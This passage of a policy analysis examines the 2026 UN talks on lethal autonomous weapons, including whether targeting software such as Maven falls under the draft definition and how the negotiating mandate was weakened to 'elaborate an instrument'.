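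For weapons that remained legal, the draft required human judgement and control, and listed four measures to put this into practice. It also set requirements for a weapon's whole life. Developers would have to test it in realistic and varied conditions, and its operation would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch would lift its moratorium only if targeting software had the same four qualities. The moratorium would thus extend a standard that diplomats had drafted for weapons to decision-support software.

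Some of this became weaker before the group adopted the report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted version heavily watered down and blames those two countries. Other treaty supporters judged the report less harshly. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), said the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country chaired the group, welcomed the agreement as an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

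States can also accept a text while disagreeing about what it means. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law), according to a UN transcript. It added that the references do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and it opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Negotiators trying to turn the report into a treaty would have to reopen all three points.

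### Would the rules cover Maven?

The draft definition almost certainly does not cover the use of Maven in the war in Iran. When an officer approved a building that Maven had recommended and a missile then struck it, a person had intervened before the attack. The same applies to the strike on the school in Minab, if US officials are right that people made the final decisions. SIPRI likewise concluded, from an earlier draft, that the definition would not cover decision-support systems. Some participants have argued that the group could still discuss them, because its mandate refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" autonomous weapons.

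A bigger problem is that the definition does not specify how much the person has to do. An officer who approves 180 names an hour without opening a file still intervenes, in the sense that nothing happens until the officer clicks. The July draft's requirements for human judgement would not apply, because they cover only systems that meet the definition, and the officer's click keeps this one outside it. A state could therefore avoid the rules by having a person approve targets with no time to think, while a carefully tested autonomous weapon would be subject to them.

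Two changes to the definition could bring some software back in. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated". According to EJIL: Talk!, this suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. Under that reading, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The adopted version requires only that the components operate together. The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! questions whether it does.

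The word "capable" also changes the definition's scope. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the component that spots a target may change from one day to the next. Read literally, the definition could cover any component that can contribute to an attack without human intervention, even one that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare.

If Maven sends a drone to an area where it has detected missile launchers, and the drone chooses which vehicle to attack, the drone is clearly an autonomous weapon. Under the new wording, Maven might be part of the same system, because the two work together to find and attack the target. If Maven could pass targets straight to armed drones, but commanders always kept the approval step switched on, lawyers could argue either way about whether it was an autonomous weapon, because "capable" could refer to what the machinery could do or to how the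 military has set it up.

If Maven counted as part of such a system, it might need a weapons review under Article 36. The classification matters most for governments that, like the United States, review only weapons and weapon systems. But Article 36 does not bind the United States, and the September report is not binding. EJIL: Talk! also finds it unclear whether the drafters intended such a broad reading. Negotiators could settle the matter in a future treaty by including a sentence on decision support.

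### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC thought the July draft was good enough to start negotiations but wanted a treaty to go further. In August it proposed two additions.

The first rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, meaning any weapon triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The rule would prohibit a drone that recognises soldiers but not one that recognises tanks, even though an attack on a tank would kill its crew.

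The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are legally protected, and a machine would have to recognise them from a gesture or the position of their bodies. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. A supporter of autonomous weapons could reply that sensors may eventually recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier does. That would not address the concern about police forces and armed groups, which does not depend on how well the weapons work.

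The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are targets only because of their use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to carrying civilians before the strike. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July version did not.

This distinction would also be useful for decision-support systems. A missile launcher is a military object wherever it is, but a building's status can change, as it did in Minab. A rule for targeting software could require a recent check of any target whose status depends on its use, and allow older data for the rest. The rule would need exceptions, since a launcher can move next to a hospital. Nobody has proposed such a rule in the CCW talks.

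### Support before the conference

Pressure for negotiations grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number had passed 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of the treaty's members. On 25 August, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for urgent rules and warned that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

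On 29 October, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. The other 30 UN members voted against, abstained or did not vote. The committee's earlier resolutions on the subject received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Support in the year of the Iran war was therefore higher than in 2025, but about the same as in 2023. The obstacle was in Geneva, where a single party could block an agreement regardless of the size of the majority.

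The war in Ukraine has probably influenced these talks more than the one in Iran, though the evidence is indirect. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 100 countries cited AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East when they pushed for a binding agreement. These examples do not show which war mattered most, but Ukraine is much closer to the subject of the talks. Both sides there jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. The AI that drew attention in Iran helped people choose targets, which is outside the definition. The parties also set the group's deadline in 2023, before the Iran war.

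Governments came to the November conference with different plans for what should follow:

- A group led by Ireland proposed negotiations in 2027 over three sessions, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The sessions would have totalled 25 days, two and a half times as many as the expert group had in 2026. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline at the conference.
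- A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week, Løvold reports.
- The United States wanted a five-year process without a binding result.

A Guardian report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), describes the Irish plan. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, which is also its approach to decision support.

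### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Much of the later bargaining took place in private. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Science Diplomat noted that this count includes states that were only open to one. Even if all 98 were parties to the convention and firmly in favour, any one of the 30 other parties could have blocked the instrument.

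The table follows the main proposal through the last days, as Løvold describes them.

| Time | Proposed wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the talks and their result might be weaker |
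| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No longer a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiations, prohibitions or restrictions mentioned |

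The term "framework protocol" confused delegates on Friday, because the CCW is already a framework with its own protocols. That afternoon the talks ran past their deadline, and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not instructed it to agree to any negotiations. At 2:00 it still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference ended just before 5:00.

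Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. The accounts are compatible. Russia refused the last compromise, but the United States had earlier helped weaken the text, and nobody can know whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

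The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggest, because states have "elaborated" binding treaties before. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the CCW's experts have to write an "instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Losing the word "protocol" was therefore the greater setback for supporters of a treaty, and they had given it up before the argument over "negotiate" ended.

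### Progress or failure?

The conference's president and the UN's disarmament chief both presented the outcome as progress. This view has some merit. The new mandate is for an instrument, rather than elements of one as before. It ends in 2028, and the experts can start from the September report. A binding result also remains possible. The conference left that question to the expert group's recommendation, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

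Campaigners considered the outcome a failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Her phrase includes software like Maven, but a treaty based on the September definition would not cover most such software. Even if the conference had agreed to negotiate, a treaty would have done little to protect civilians in an attack like the one in Minab unless the negotiators had widened its scope.

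On autonomous weapons themselves, the campaigners have the better argument. The expert group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, and the parties must then decide by consensus whether to follow it. Russia can therefore repeat in 2028 the objection it made in 2026, and its delegates have given no sign of dropping it. Meanwhile, armies will have two more years to buy weapons that a later treaty might ban, and governments that have bought them will have less reason to accept the ban.

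The experts could still use the two years for drafting. States disagree about what human control means in practice, and the experts could settle some of these disagreements without deciding whether their text will be binding. If they produced precise rules, a group of states could later adopt them elsewhere.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to go outside the CCW. People were already discussing the idea when the expert group met in March, days after the first strikes on Iran. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spoke of the risk of a breakaway treaty, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

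States have twice negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW after disappointing talks there. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, which they completed in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. Participants in such talks set their own rules, so no single country can block the text. Supporters could also use the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Every UN member could then take part, including more than 60 that are not parties to the CCW.

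A treaty written either way could include the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people. It could also regulate police use, which a CCW protocol would not cover because the convention applies to armed conflict. Its drafters could choose a wider definition and require minimum checks for targeting software.

But the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join such a treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined either of the earlier treaties. A new treaty may still influence them, as India's moratorium on exporting mines suggests. Its members may leave when they feel threatened, though. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the mine treaty by early 2026 because they feared Russia. Countries that had banned autonomous weapons would face similar pressure in a war if the enemy could jam their drones and had drones that no longer needed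 a pilot.

A wider treaty would also be harder to accept for the governments that asked for negotiations in October. They include France, Germany and Italy, which belong to NATO, and NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. A treaty that set minimum checks for targeting software would require them to change how they use Maven, but one limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not.
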